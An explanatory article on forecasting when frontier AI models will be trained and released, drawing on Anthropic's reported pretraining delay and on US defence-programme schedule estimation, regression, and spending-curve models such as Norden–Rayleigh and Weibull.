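# Forecasting When Frontier AI Systems Will Be Trained and Released from Compute, Funding and Organisation

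## What does a forecast of a frontier AI schedule predict, and from what?

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and only a few companies build them. A forecast of their schedule estimates when a developer will train such a model and when others will be able to use it. Outsiders base the estimate on things they can measure: the money developers commit, the computing power they install, the abilities of earlier models, and the kind of organisation doing the work.

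Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026. Pretraining is the first large training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how far the model acts as its makers intend). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the delay does not affect the models already on sale. No release date changed, because Anthropic had never given one for the delayed model.

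### Five different dates

A forecast can predict the start of pretraining, the end of training, internal deployment, limited release or general release. People often treat these as one event, but the gaps between them can be long.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, and a release need not follow. Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, but by November Amodei would only say that it would come "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished training the model and was using it in-house to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, which relays the claim, gives a plausible commercial motive. Large models cost more to run, so a company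 that can move most of a large model's ability into a small one has little reason to sell the large one. The claim rests on SemiAnalysis's word, and Bloomberg and The Information had reported that the leading labs were disappointed with their recent large training runs. If SemiAnalysis was right, a forecast that training would finish in 2024 was correct even though the model was not released that year.

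Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so "the start of internal deployment" can mean either of two dates two weeks apart.

In a limited release, a developer gives a model only to chosen users. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model larger and more expensive than its Opus line. The newsletter post *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* describes access for people who work on cybersecurity. The public later got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, the main subject of *AI 172 The First Fable*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, relays Amodei's account that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. A correct forecast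 of when a Mythos-class model would exist would therefore have been about four months earlier than one of when the public could use it.

### From money to release

Behind all five dates lies a chain of purchases and work, and outsiders see its two ends far better than its middle.

| Link | What happens | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer raises funds and signs contracts for computing power | A good deal, through funding rounds, announcements and stock-market filings |
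| Site and power | A builder secures land and electricity and puts up a data centre | A good deal, since permits and construction are hard to hide |
| Chips | Suppliers deliver processors and technicians install them | Total sales and some deliveries, but seldom which chips will train which model |
| Pretraining | The model learns from very large amounts of data | Almost nothing unless the developer announces it |
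| Post-training | The developer shapes the pretrained model into a usable system | Almost nothing |
| Testing | Staff and outside groups look for faults and dangerous abilities | Some of it, mostly afterwards, in published test results |
| Release | Chosen users, then perhaps everyone, get access | General release fully, limited release in part |

The money link became much easier to follow for Anthropic in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a rival developer that rents out chips, over terms that run into 2029. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the company's commitments to rent chips and servers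 since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. The filing also gave an early look at the hidden middle of the chain by disclosing a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new base model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Amodei's announcement gave the months five weeks later.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. When a developer rents computing power, the companies that own the hardware do much of this spending, so part of the capex behind Claude appears in other companies' accounts. Lead time is the interval between a decision to spend and the day the resulting hardware is ready for use. Anthropic concluded its SpaceXAI agreements between May and October 2026 and expected the full capacity in December, a lead time of two to seven months. Such short lead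 times are consistent with renting chips already in place or on order, whereas building a new data centre would be expected to take longer.

An outsider who knew only about the December delivery might have guessed that Anthropic's next large run would begin around the turn of the year. That guess would match January, but for a different reason from the one Amodei gave, and a rental contract doesn't show which run the chips will be used for. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Getting the date right therefore doesn't confirm the cause, which a forecaster would need to know before using it to predict the next date.

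Amodei described the middle of the chain in the 2024 interview that The Decoder covered. Pretraining can take months on tens of thousands of chips. The model then learns from human experts' ratings of its outputs, and internal tests and outside safety checks follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A developer can therefore release better models while its next pretraining run waits. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month when the delayed run should have begun.

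The usual measure of a training effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. People also use "compute" on its own to mean this speed or the hardware itself.

A model's total compute depends on what is counted. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, counts the compute that trained the final model across all its stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on their openness, has a separate entry for compute that includes research and development. Only this larger figure includes experiments and abandoned runs. Because these also use chips, a forecaster who divides the smaller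 figure by a company's whole computing capacity will underestimate how long the training run takes.

How long each link takes also depends on the organisational regime, meaning who controls development and under what rules. A private firm can move its own dates, as Anthropic did. A government programme depends on public budgets and official approvals, and a firm under binding release conditions must satisfy someone else before it proceeds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants American law to impose such conditions. According to Diario TI's summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. They would also have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and at launch. If Congress passed such a law, forecasters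 would have to add the waiting period to the chain, because faster chips would not shorten it.

### Dates, levels and probabilities

Some forecasts predict an event, such as the start of a training run, which happens on a particular day and which someone with access can verify. Others predict how capable the best model will be by a certain date, or when a model will first reach a certain score. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The model itself may take much less time to complete such tasks.

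An event forecast can be right when a level forecast is wrong, and vice versa. A company can release its model on the expected day but fall short of the expected level, or reach that level in February but not announce it until June.

A level forecast also needs more definition than an event forecast. Costa (2026), in the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asks for an exact target, a quantity to measure progress against, and a rule for deciding when a model has crossed the threshold. For the forecast "a 40-hour time horizon by the end of 2027", the target has to include the version of the test, because a new set of tasks can give the same model a different horizon. Progress may be measured against calendar time or training compute. The rule has to specify whether only METR's central estimate must pass 40 hours or the bottom of its error range must too. That choice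 could easily shift the date by months.

A loosely defined target can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and its human authors checked it.) They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar but also requires economic deployment, was 2116, 69 years later.

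"January 2027" is a point forecast, a single date. Amodei's announcement gave an earliest date but no latest one. He spoke of a delay of "at least six weeks" and said, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. A probability distribution can include the possibility of a longer delay. For illustration, a forecaster might give a 55% chance that pretraining starts by the end of January, 80% by the end of March and 95% by the end of June, leaving 5% for later or never. The median of that forecast falls in January, but someone who has to keep a testing team free would do better to plan around March.

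Distributions are also easier to score fairly. Almost every point forecast misses by some amount, and a single miss is little evidence about the quality of the method. With many probability forecasts, we can check whether events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

### Three ways to arrive at a date

One method is regression on past programmes. The analyst gathers a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate for its duration. She records how long each took, along with characteristics such as its cost, and fits an equation to them. Such an equation is called a schedule estimating relationship, and a simple version is

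T = a × X^b

where T is the duration, X is the driver (the measurable quantity that predicts it, here cost), and a and b come from the fit. If b were 0.25, a project sixteen times as expensive would take twice as long. The attraction is that the old projects had their share of redesigns and funding gaps, so the estimate allows for ordinary misfortune without anyone having to list it. The method needs start dates as well as end dates, though, and for frontier models the public record consists mostly of end dates.

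Extrapolation of a trend needs less knowledge of any particular project. If a quantity L doubles every d months, and it stands at L₀ today, then the waiting time until it reaches a target L* is

d × log₂(L* / L₀)

Going from a time horizon of 5 hours to one of 40 hours takes three doublings. That is nine months if each doubling takes three months, a year if it takes four, and a year and a half if it takes six, so a modest disagreement about the doubling time moves the forecast date substantially. The forecast gives the date when the best model from any company should reach 40 hours, but not which company will build it. Because capability rises in jumps as new models arrive, the first model to reach 40 hours will come a little before or after that date.

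The third method is to add up the stages, in the simplest case

T = pretraining + post-training + testing

with a wait for chips in front if the hardware is late. This is how a project manager inside the company would probably begin, and it has a well-known trap. Suppose that each of the three stages takes two months, with a 30% chance that it takes four. Every stage will probably finish on time, and the naive total is six months. But if the stages are independent, the chance that all three finish on time is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and the median total is eight months.

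Stages can also overlap, and later ones can make up for earlier delays. If a three-month training run starts six weeks late but uses 50% more chips, it finishes only about two weeks late, provided its speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. So Anthropic's six weeks may not mean a six-week delay to whatever the company eventually releases.

Expert surveys and prediction markets collect judgements that may rest on any of these methods or on none. When two methods agree, it is worth checking whether they share inputs. For example, a forecast that adds up the durations of development stages can't independently confirm a compute trend if its pretraining time comes from that trend.

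These forecasts are harder to make because closed developers, which keep their models' internal parameters private, rarely publish the inputs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only IBM and Writer disclosed all of the following: their final training run's compute, energy use and water use, and their compute including research and development. Costa found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample, including every one from 2026. Planned dates are even scarcer. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date.

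## How do defence programmes estimate how long development will take?

The US Department of Defense has decades of records on how long it takes to develop aircraft, missiles and radars. Its largest projects are legally designated "major defense acquisition programs". *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, 2023) gives the thresholds as more than $525 million for research, development, test and evaluation, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. Officials can also designate a programme of special interest. Congress requires annual reports on these programmes' costs and dates, which analysts use to fit schedule estimating relationships (SERs).

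### Building the equation

In *Benchmarking Schedules for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, Light, Leonard and colleagues (2018) at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, built their schedule estimating relationships (SERs) from a database covering more than 40 years. They left out cancelled programmes, and also ships and submarines, which go through a somewhat different buying process.

The analyst then defines the start and end of the period to be estimated. The usual start is Milestone B, the review after which a programme enters full engineering development. Light and colleagues fitted one equation for the time to the first contract for low-rate initial production (a small early batch) and another for the time to initial operational capability, when the armed forces can first use the system.

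Defining milestones carelessly can seriously distort schedule estimates. Jardine, Moseley and colleagues (2019), in *Schedule Estimating Relationship (SER) Development Using Missile and Radar Datasets*, compiled records of 58 missile and 53 radar programmes for the Navy's cost-analysis centre. They point out that the Pentagon changed its third milestone in 2000. It used to mark the decision to begin full-rate production and now marks low-rate production, which on average comes more than two years earlier. Several older studies had treated the two as the same event.

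Next the analyst chooses drivers whose values she will know when she makes the forecast. Boyd and Mundt (1993) insist on this in *Schedule Estimating Relationships for the Engineering and Manufacturing Development*. An equation that uses the number of redesigns might fit old programmes well, but nobody knows that number at the start of a new one. Light and colleagues considered the estimated development cost, the type of weapon, the service buying it and several other characteristics recorded at Milestone B. Many had no statistically significant relation to duration.

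The fit itself is ordinary regression. Taking logarithms turns the simple equation T = a × X^b into a straight line, log T = log a + b log X. With several drivers, the general form is

log T = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + e

where the b's come from past programmes and e is the error, the part of the duration that the drivers leave unexplained. Logarithms keep the predicted duration above zero. They also make errors proportional, so a long programme can miss by more months than a short one.

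Finally, the analyst reports the spread of e along with the central estimate. Suppose an equation predicts a median of 84 months and e has a standard deviation of 0.3. Then about 80% of similar programmes should take between 57 and 123 months. If the official plan allows 60 months, the programme has roughly a 13% chance of meeting it by this equation. Plotting the chance of finishing within each possible duration produces what cost analysts call an S-curve. Light and colleagues used S-curves to check the official plans of five Air Force programmes, including the KC-46 tanker aircraft.

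### What a 42.9% fit is worth

In 2016 Jimenez, White and colleagues fitted an SER to 56 programmes from all the US military services. Their equation predicts the time from Milestone B to initial operational capability and explains 42.9% of the variation in it. It has four predictors, and their abstract gives a direction only for the strongest:

- The share of the development budget allocated by Milestone B. A larger share spent on reducing technical risk beforehand may shorten the schedule.
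- Whether the programme creates a new system or modifies an existing one. Modifications are probably faster. Etemadi (2021), in *Schedule Risks Associated with Middle Tier Acquisition*, found a lower median duration for them among aircraft and missile programmes.
- Whether Milestone B fell in 1985 or later, a cut-off given in the thesis behind the study, Jimenez's *Predicting Schedule Duration for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2016). The date stands in for changes in acquisition policy, and its direction is hard to guess from other work.
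- The amount of money, adjusted for inflation, that the programme received before Milestone B. Etemadi found that larger development budgets go with longer schedules, but that result concerns the whole budget, so it doesn't settle the sign here.

*Telling Time* (Pickar and Franck, 2022) offers two possible explanations for the effect of early spending. Early work may give the department better information for choosing a contractor, or it may leave less to do after Milestone B. In the second case, a programme could look faster without delivering anything sooner, because some of its work took place before Milestone B, where the measured time begins.

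An R² of 0.429 means that the equation's squared errors total 42.9% less than those of a forecaster who always quotes the average. The typical error, which is roughly the square root of the average squared error, is only about 24% smaller. The missile programmes that Jardine and colleagues studied took an average of 91 months from Milestone B to initial operational capability, with a standard deviation of 29 months. If those durations are treated as roughly bell-shaped, a forecaster with no equation would give an 80% range of 54 to 128 months. An equation as good as Jimenez and colleagues' would narrow that to 63 to 119 months for a typical missile, but a range of more than four and a half years is still too wide for choosing a delivery month.

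Some of the unexplained variation is bad luck, but much of it probably comes from factors the equation omits, such as technical difficulty, the contractor's competence or a later budget cut. A well-informed insider might therefore estimate development time more accurately than the equation does.

### Different samples give different answers

Jardine and colleagues tried to predict durations from technical characteristics, such as a missile's weight, range and speed or a radar's power and antenna size. They ran hundreds of regressions and accepted none. The best missile equation explained about 8% of the variation. Two radar equations passed the team's tests of significance and fit, but one used data from six radars and the other from eight. With hundreds of attempts, a few such passes are likely by chance, so the team was right to reject them.

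Boyd and Mundt had more success with 56 bombers, transports, tankers and surveillance aircraft. (The 2016 study's sample was the same size by coincidence.) They divided development into subphases ending in events such as the first prototype flight and the first delivery to the operating command, and fitted an SER to each. According to Pickar and Franck, the useful predictors were the date development began, the aircraft's size, whether it had a combat mission, and whether the programme built prototypes. Unlike aircraft size in this study, missile and radar specifications had almost no predictive value in the Navy's data.

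Boyd and Mundt included choices about how to run the programme, whereas the Navy team tested mainly the hardware. Boyd and Mundt also note an earlier finding that the performance measures that predict a system's cost don't necessarily predict its schedule. But technical details can predict schedule when they reflect how hard the system is to develop. *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016) describes an index of space-probe complexity by Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, which combined details such as propulsion, instruments and data links. The index was strongly related to development time. Nearly all the missions that failed, wholly or partly, were ones NASA had tried to develop faster than the index implied.

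None of these equations shows what would happen if a manager changed one of its drivers. For example, programmes with prototypes tend to take longer, but Pickar and Franck suggest that managers build prototypes because a programme is ambitious. Cancelling the prototype would not make such a programme easy, and might well delay it.

The Middle Tier programmes are a test of whether new rules can shorten development. Congress created this route for prototypes and systems that the department wants within five years, compared with about eight years for a major programme. Etemadi fitted a regression that explains 65% of the variation in duration, in which the Middle Tier label lowers the predicted duration by 39 months. On its face, this equation is better than the 2016 one and shows a large effect of organisational regime.

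There are three reasons to discount this result. The Middle Tier programmes were so new that none had yet reported a delay past 60 months, so their durations were largely planned ones. One of the other predictors is the percentage change in the development budget, which nobody knows at the start. The typical error was also still about 35 months. Etemadi's simulations put the chance that a Middle Tier programme would run past 60 months at 3%, 20% or 47%, depending on the assumed distribution. The 47% came from the simulation based on the regression. Etemadi concludes that the risk is below 20%, which fits the first two figures better than the third.

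Experience from before the Middle Tier existed is less encouraging. Etemadi cites a review of about 330 major programmes, of which only 18 qualified as accelerated, meaning they had an urgent, specific requirement and available technology. Nine of those 18 delivered a prototype or initial capability within five years.

### Why programmes finish late

Delay is the time a programme takes beyond its planned duration, so a ten-year programme that finishes on schedule has no delay. According to Jardine and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported an average delay of 38% in delivering operational capability across 86 major programmes in the 2017 portfolio. A delay of that size would extend a 70-month plan to about 97 months.

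Boyd and Mundt collected earlier averages of 54% for the 1950s, 32% for the late 1960s and 19% for the late 1970s. The 38% figure is higher than the last two, but this may not mean that performance worsened again, because the samples differ and the definitions may too.

Tate studied about 100 programmes and subprogrammes and found that the median time from initiation to initial operational capability had stayed at roughly eight years since the late 1980s. In the same symposium volume, *Toward Realistic Acquisition Schedule Estimates* (Franck, Hildebrandt and Udis, 2016) argued that development times were rising steadily. Its main evidence was tactical fighters, above all the F-35, which took 22 years from the start of its concept programme in 1993 to the first operational declaration in 2015. The two findings are compatible, because Tate also saw an upward trend among the programmes that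 spend most on procurement, and because measuring from the concept stage gives a longer development time than measuring from Milestone B.

Tate found that delay is "associated primarily with overly optimistic schedule estimates". He measured the optimism of a plan as

(average duration for that type of system − planned duration) / average duration

A six-year plan for a type of system that usually takes eight years is therefore 25% optimistic. Programmes with more optimistic plans slipped more, whether they were new systems or modifications. This counts against the idea that plans were short only because the programmes were easier, since easier programmes would have met their short plans.

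Tate adds that the average slip was larger than the optimism, and suggests that optimism may be a symptom of a deeper problem or may itself cause further delays. Part of the gap is arithmetic. If the six-year plan ends up taking the usual eight years, the programme has slipped by two years out of six, or 33%, although its plan was only 25% optimistic. Both measures are also calculated from the planned duration, so random planning errors would produce some correlation between them. The finding is good evidence that plans are too short, but it doesn't show how much delay a realistic plan would have prevented, since funding cuts and changed requirements also delay programmes.

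There are also good reasons to expect plans to be optimistic. Tate says that the first schedule is often imposed from outside, with little regard for what the programme contains. The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle, for example, had a delivery date before it had a design concept. Pickar and Franck argue that a bidder who gives a realistic date may lose the contract to one who gives an optimistic date, and that the winner of a large contract is hard to replace once delays appear.

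The records also omit many of the worst cases. According to a review that Tate cites, only about a quarter of the Army's development spending between 1995 and 2009 went to programmes that delivered anything to the field. Programmes cancelled before completion would often have taken longer than average, so a dataset of completed programmes makes development look faster than it is. An SER fitted to such data estimates how long a programme will take, assuming it is completed.

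### Work that runs in parallel

An SER treats the programme as a single unit. Franck and colleagues describe two other ways to think about its length: as the result of managers' trade-offs between cost, performance and time, or as the result of many tasks that depend on one another. To model the tasks, planners draw a network showing which ones must finish before others can begin. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and it sets the earliest finish date. Planners can also use spending-profile curves, which tie a programme's length to the pace of its funding.

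A basic network gives each task one duration. Schedule-risk analysis gives each task a range of durations instead. A computer then draws from those ranges thousands of times and counts how often the whole project finishes by each date. This makes a large difference when tasks run in parallel. If the next stage can't begin until three independent strands of work are done, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, that stage has only about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of beginning on time. With ten such strands, the chance would be about 11%.

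An early finish in one stage can make up for a delay in the next when stages follow one another, but not when strands run in parallel, because the next stage can't start until every strand is finished. To have an 80% chance of starting the next stage on time, the project would need each of its three strands to be about 93% likely to finish on time.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a single cause, such as a budget freeze, delayed either all three strands or none, the chance of all three finishing on time would be 80%. If no two strands were ever late together, it would be only 40%. Shared causes are common in real projects, so the true figure will often be above 51%, but the planner has to justify expecting the delays to be linked.

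### Does any of this transfer to AI developers?

The most serious obstacle is the number of completed cases. Statisticians correct R² for the number of predictors with the formula

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

where n is the number of cases and p the number of predictors. For the 2016 study, with 56 cases and four predictors, 0.429 becomes 0.384, as Jimenez reports. With only ten frontier models, the same 0.429 would become about −0.03, so the equation would be no better than quoting the average. Four columns of random numbers would, on average, "explain" 44% of the variation among ten cases. A forecaster could add smaller and older models to enlarge the sample, but a model that trained in a few days tells us little about a run that occupies a whole data centre for months.

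Short product cycles let a forecaster learn sooner whether her method works, because new cases arrive every few months, but they also make small errors in dates matter more. The missile programmes had an average gap of two months between the milestone decision and the contract award. An analyst can use that average to estimate a missing date and add little error to a development time of 91 months. For a four-month training run, an uncertainty of two months would be half the duration.

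AI developers also don't publish series of planned and actual dates. Defence analysts have these dates because Congress requires them, though Jardine and colleagues still found official annual reports for only nine of their 53 radars. Anthropic has disclosed one pretraining delay, which is too little data for a regression. Without planned dates, researchers could not reproduce Tate's result on optimism for most AI models.

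AI developers also don't share a fixed set of milestones, and defence analysts have had the same problem with software. Etemadi found that programmes using agile development, which delivers a product in small increments, did not always have a clear end date, and used the latest delivery date or the last date in the budget instead. A frontier model that its developer keeps updating after release is more like these programmes than a missile programme.

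Management decisions would be hard to predict even with good data. Pickar and Franck illustrate this with an imaginary project of two tasks, each of which takes one or two periods. The manager can stop a task early and accept worse performance. She can also bring in the second team early and risk paying it to wait, or bring it in later and risk a delay. An outsider who knew exactly how long both tasks needed would still not know the completion date. AI developers can likewise release a weaker model on time or hold it back for more work, and they seldom say in advance which they prefer. A government-led AI project might be easier to forecast if it had public budgets and formal reviews, though there would be no completed projects of its kind to base a forecast on.

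An AI forecast should therefore not use coefficients from a defence SER, the eight-year median or the 38% delay, because those numbers describe particular institutions building particular kinds of machine. A forecaster can still handle evidence in the same way, by fixing the start and end events before collecting any dates, using only information that was available at the start, and keeping abandoned models in the record. For example, a dataset of planned releases should include Claude 3.5 Opus even though it has no release date.

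The distinction between new systems and modifications looks useful too. Tate lists upgrades that use mature technology among the few things the Pentagon can get quickly. The nearest equivalent in AI is a release that improves an existing pretrained model through more post-training. A new base model needs a new pretraining run and probably belongs in a separate reference class. Mixing the two would make the typical wait for a new base model look too short.

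Forecasters can work out the odds that several parallel tasks will all finish on time without historical data from defence. A large training run may need chips, prepared data and security work to be ready together. A forecaster who gives each an 80% chance of being ready by a certain date should give the run less than an 80% chance of starting by then, unless there is reason to think that the three will succeed or fail together.

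With so few cases, the Navy team's fallback is more promising than a regression. Jardine and colleagues recommended comparing a new plan with the distribution of past durations and with the most similar earlier programmes. If a developer's last five comparable training runs took three, three, four, five and six months, and it now plans to finish one in three months, the plan is 29% optimistic by Tate's measure, because the average is 4.2 months. Only two of the five earlier runs were that fast. The company may have a good reason, such as a larger cluster of chips, in which case the forecaster should ask whether those chips are already running.

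## How does the pace of funding limit the pace of development?

Defence analysts' regressions treat a programme's cost as a single total, so they can't show what happens when the same money arrives more slowly. Analysts study that with curves that describe how spending rises and falls over a programme's life.

### The Norden–Rayleigh curve

The curve began as a theory about staffing. Its originator, P. V. Norden, pictured a development project as a fixed stock of problems. The team solves them at a rate that depends on how skilled it has become and on how many problems remain. Brown (2002), in *Forecasting Research & Development Program Budgets Using the Weibull Model*, gives the derivation. If w is the share of the work done, and skill grows in proportion to time, then

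dw/dt = 2at × (1 − w)

where a measures how quickly the team builds up skill. If the whole project takes an amount of effort K, the solution for the effort spent by time t is

E(t) = K(1 − exp(−at²))

The rate of spending is the slope of this curve, 2Kat × exp(−at²). It rises while the team is learning and falls as the problems run out. Setting the derivative of that rate to zero gives the time of the peak:

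t_p = 1/√(2a)

The curve approaches K but never reaches it, so analysts usually count a programme as finished at 97% of K. Solving exp(−at²) = 0.03 puts that point at about 2.65 × t_p, so spending peaks roughly 38% of the way through the programme. Defence analysts apply the curve to spending instead of staff, after adjusting for inflation.

A programme with K = $10 billion whose spending peaks at the end of year two has a = 1/8. Its spending peaks at K × exp(−½) / t_p = 10 × 0.607 / 2, or about $3.0 billion a year. The programme finishes after 2.65 × 2, or about 5.3 years.

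Now suppose the funder won't pay more than $2 billion a year. If the total and the shape of the curve stay the same, spending has to peak at 10 × 0.607 / 2 = 3.03 years, and the programme finishes after about 8.0 years. Cutting peak spending by a third makes the programme about 50% longer.

Keeping the shape is a strong assumption, though. The stretched programme spends only $0.5 billion in its first year, even though the cap would have allowed the $1.2 billion in the original plan. *A Capacity-Aware Parr Model for Agile Projects* (Colla, 2026) proposes a different rule for software teams, in which work proceeds at the pace the project calls for or the pace capacity allows, whichever is lower. Colla uses another curve, but the rule also works with this one. It slows the example only while the original plan would have exceeded $2 billion a year, and the programme finishes after about 6.1 years.

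So the same cap delays the project by either ten months or 2.7 years. I expect the shorter delay if managers can start at the original pace, and the longer one if a lower ceiling makes them hire slowly from the start. Colla's rule also leaves out rework and dependencies between tasks, so 6.1 years is probably optimistic.

### The Weibull curve in defence budgets

The Norden–Rayleigh curve has a fixed shape, and real programmes often don't. Brown cites a study by Unger in which only 52% of 37 defence programmes fitted it. The Weibull curve adds a parameter for shape:

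E(t) = K(1 − exp(−(t/δ)^β))

Here δ stretches the curve in time and β sets its shape. When β = 2, it is the Norden–Rayleigh curve. Other values of β correspond to skill that grows faster or slower than linearly with time. Brown also allows for a delayed start, because some programmes receive very little money in their first few years.

The finishing date depends heavily on the shape of the spending curve. A programme whose spending peaks after two years finishes after 9.6 years if β is 1.5, 5.3 years if β is 2, and 3.5 years if β is 3. In Brown's worked example, an upgrade to the radar of the AWACS surveillance aircraft, β is about 1.7. A programme with that β and a peak at two years would finish after about seven years.

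Brown fitted Weibull curves to 128 completed programmes and ran three statistical tests on each. Programmes with budgets lasting more than six years passed 91% of the tests, but shorter ones passed 56%. Brown attributes the difference to annual data, which give a short programme few points, and expects monthly figures would raise the pass rate to 90%. This is plausible, but Brown had no monthly figures to check it.

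A more serious problem for forecasting dates is that these models mostly take a programme's duration as an input and return a budget for each year. Brown's equation for δ is 0.726 times the programme's duration, and no other predictor improved it much. The model in *Time Phasing Aircraft R&D Using the Weibull and Beta Distributions*, by Gregory Brown (not the Brown of the 2002 thesis) and White, explains 74.6% of the variation in the annual budgets of 26 aircraft programmes, but this result also concerns how to spread the money.

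The curves have a mixed record as forecasting tools. According to Brown, a 1984 study by Abernethy found that the Norden–Rayleigh curve adequately described 21 completed Navy contracts, but the study failed in its aim of forecasting with the curve. However, CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that the curve outperformed other common estimating techniques.

There is better evidence that funding affects schedules at all. Brown reports Unger's finding that funding constraints explained 50.5% of the variation in schedule slip. I would not conclude that money causes half of all delay, because too small a budget may be one result of an optimistic plan, and Tate's work suggests that optimistic plans slip anyway.

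### Money paid and value delivered

Lee, Dezwarte and colleagues (2014), in *Applications of a Parsimonious Model of Development Programs’ Costs and Schedules*, object that spending curves confuse the money a programme pays with the value it delivers, such as finished drawings or tested components. Their alternative starts from the workers:

V = (qN − rN²) × T

V is the value the programme must deliver, N is the number of workers, T is the time in years, and q is what one worker would produce in a year without coordinating with anyone. The term rN² is the output lost to coordination. It grows with the square of N because a team of N people contains about N²/2 pairs.

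Suppose that q is one unit of work a year, r is 0.001, and the job consists of 500 units.

| Workers | Net output per year | Time needed | Worker-years paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 187.5 units | 32 months | 667 |
| 500 | 250 units | 24 months | 1,000 |
| 700 | 210 units | 29 months | 1,667 |

The fastest team has q/2r workers, which is 500 in this example. Doubling the team from 250 to 500 saves eight months and raises the total wage bill by half. A team of 700 costs two-thirds more than a team of 500 and takes longer to finish. An analyst who looked only at spending would wrongly conclude that the team of 700 was making the most progress.

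Lee and colleagues make the same point about facilities. They take a $5 billion programme, planned over 11 years with a perfect Norden–Rayleigh profile, and increase the work to $7.5 billion, with the same facility and schedule. The larger plan still has a perfect profile, but in their model some of the work planned for one year would take nearly 15% longer than a year, and they doubt the programme could keep its schedule.

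Their model can also estimate the effect of a funding cut. In their main example, a ten-year programme receives less money than planned in years three to seven. The largest cut, 26%, falls in year three, and the work planned for that year takes 1.42 years. The delay is larger than the cut alone would produce, because overheads continue while a smaller staff does the work. The programme finishes in its twelfth year, but its total cost rises by only about 3%.

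That 3% is almost certainly too low for a real programme. Lee and colleagues leave out the cost of losing staff and of hiring and training replacements, and they suggest such effects may explain the much larger increases people sometimes report. But they also assume that each year's work must finish before the next year's begins, which makes the delay longer than it would be if managers could rearrange the work.

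### Why more people don't shorten a project in proportion

Software managers have a rule of thumb for the relation between effort and time. A project's duration grows roughly with the cube root of its effort:

T ≈ c × E^(1/3)

where E is usually in person-months and c comes from earlier projects. This has the form of the simple schedule estimating relationship, with effort as the driver and an exponent of one-third. A project that needs eight times the effort takes about twice as long, with an average team four times as large.

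The rule therefore assumes that the organisation can enlarge its team. If a budget cap keeps the team at its old size, eight times the effort takes about eight times as long, whereas the cube root predicts about twice as long. A forecaster who uses the cube root therefore has to know whether the developer can enlarge its team.

The timing of funding matters as well as its size. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project can make it later, because the existing staff have to take time from their work to train them. Suppose ten engineers have two months of work left, or 20 engineer-months. Their manager adds five newcomers, who produce nothing for two months and each take up half of one experienced engineer's time. After two months the team has done only 15 engineer-months. All 15 people then finish the rest in about ten days, so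 the project ends about ten days late. If the original ten had had four months of work left, adding the same newcomers would have ended the project about ten days early.

Lee and colleagues' equation includes the permanent burden of coordinating a larger team, but not the temporary slowdown from training new team members.

### What counts as effort at an AI developer?

Researchers' time, chip use and money are all candidates, but they don't rise and fall together. Effort builds up gradually in Norden's model because people are learning the job. A rented cluster of chips can run at close to full speed soon after it opens, so spending on it jumps early instead of building up slowly. In the worked example, a programme that spent a steady $2 billion a year from the first day would spend $9.7 billion in less than five years, sooner than the uncapped programme, which starts slowly and has a long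 tail. If most of a project's cost is computing power, the 8.0-year estimate is probably much too long.

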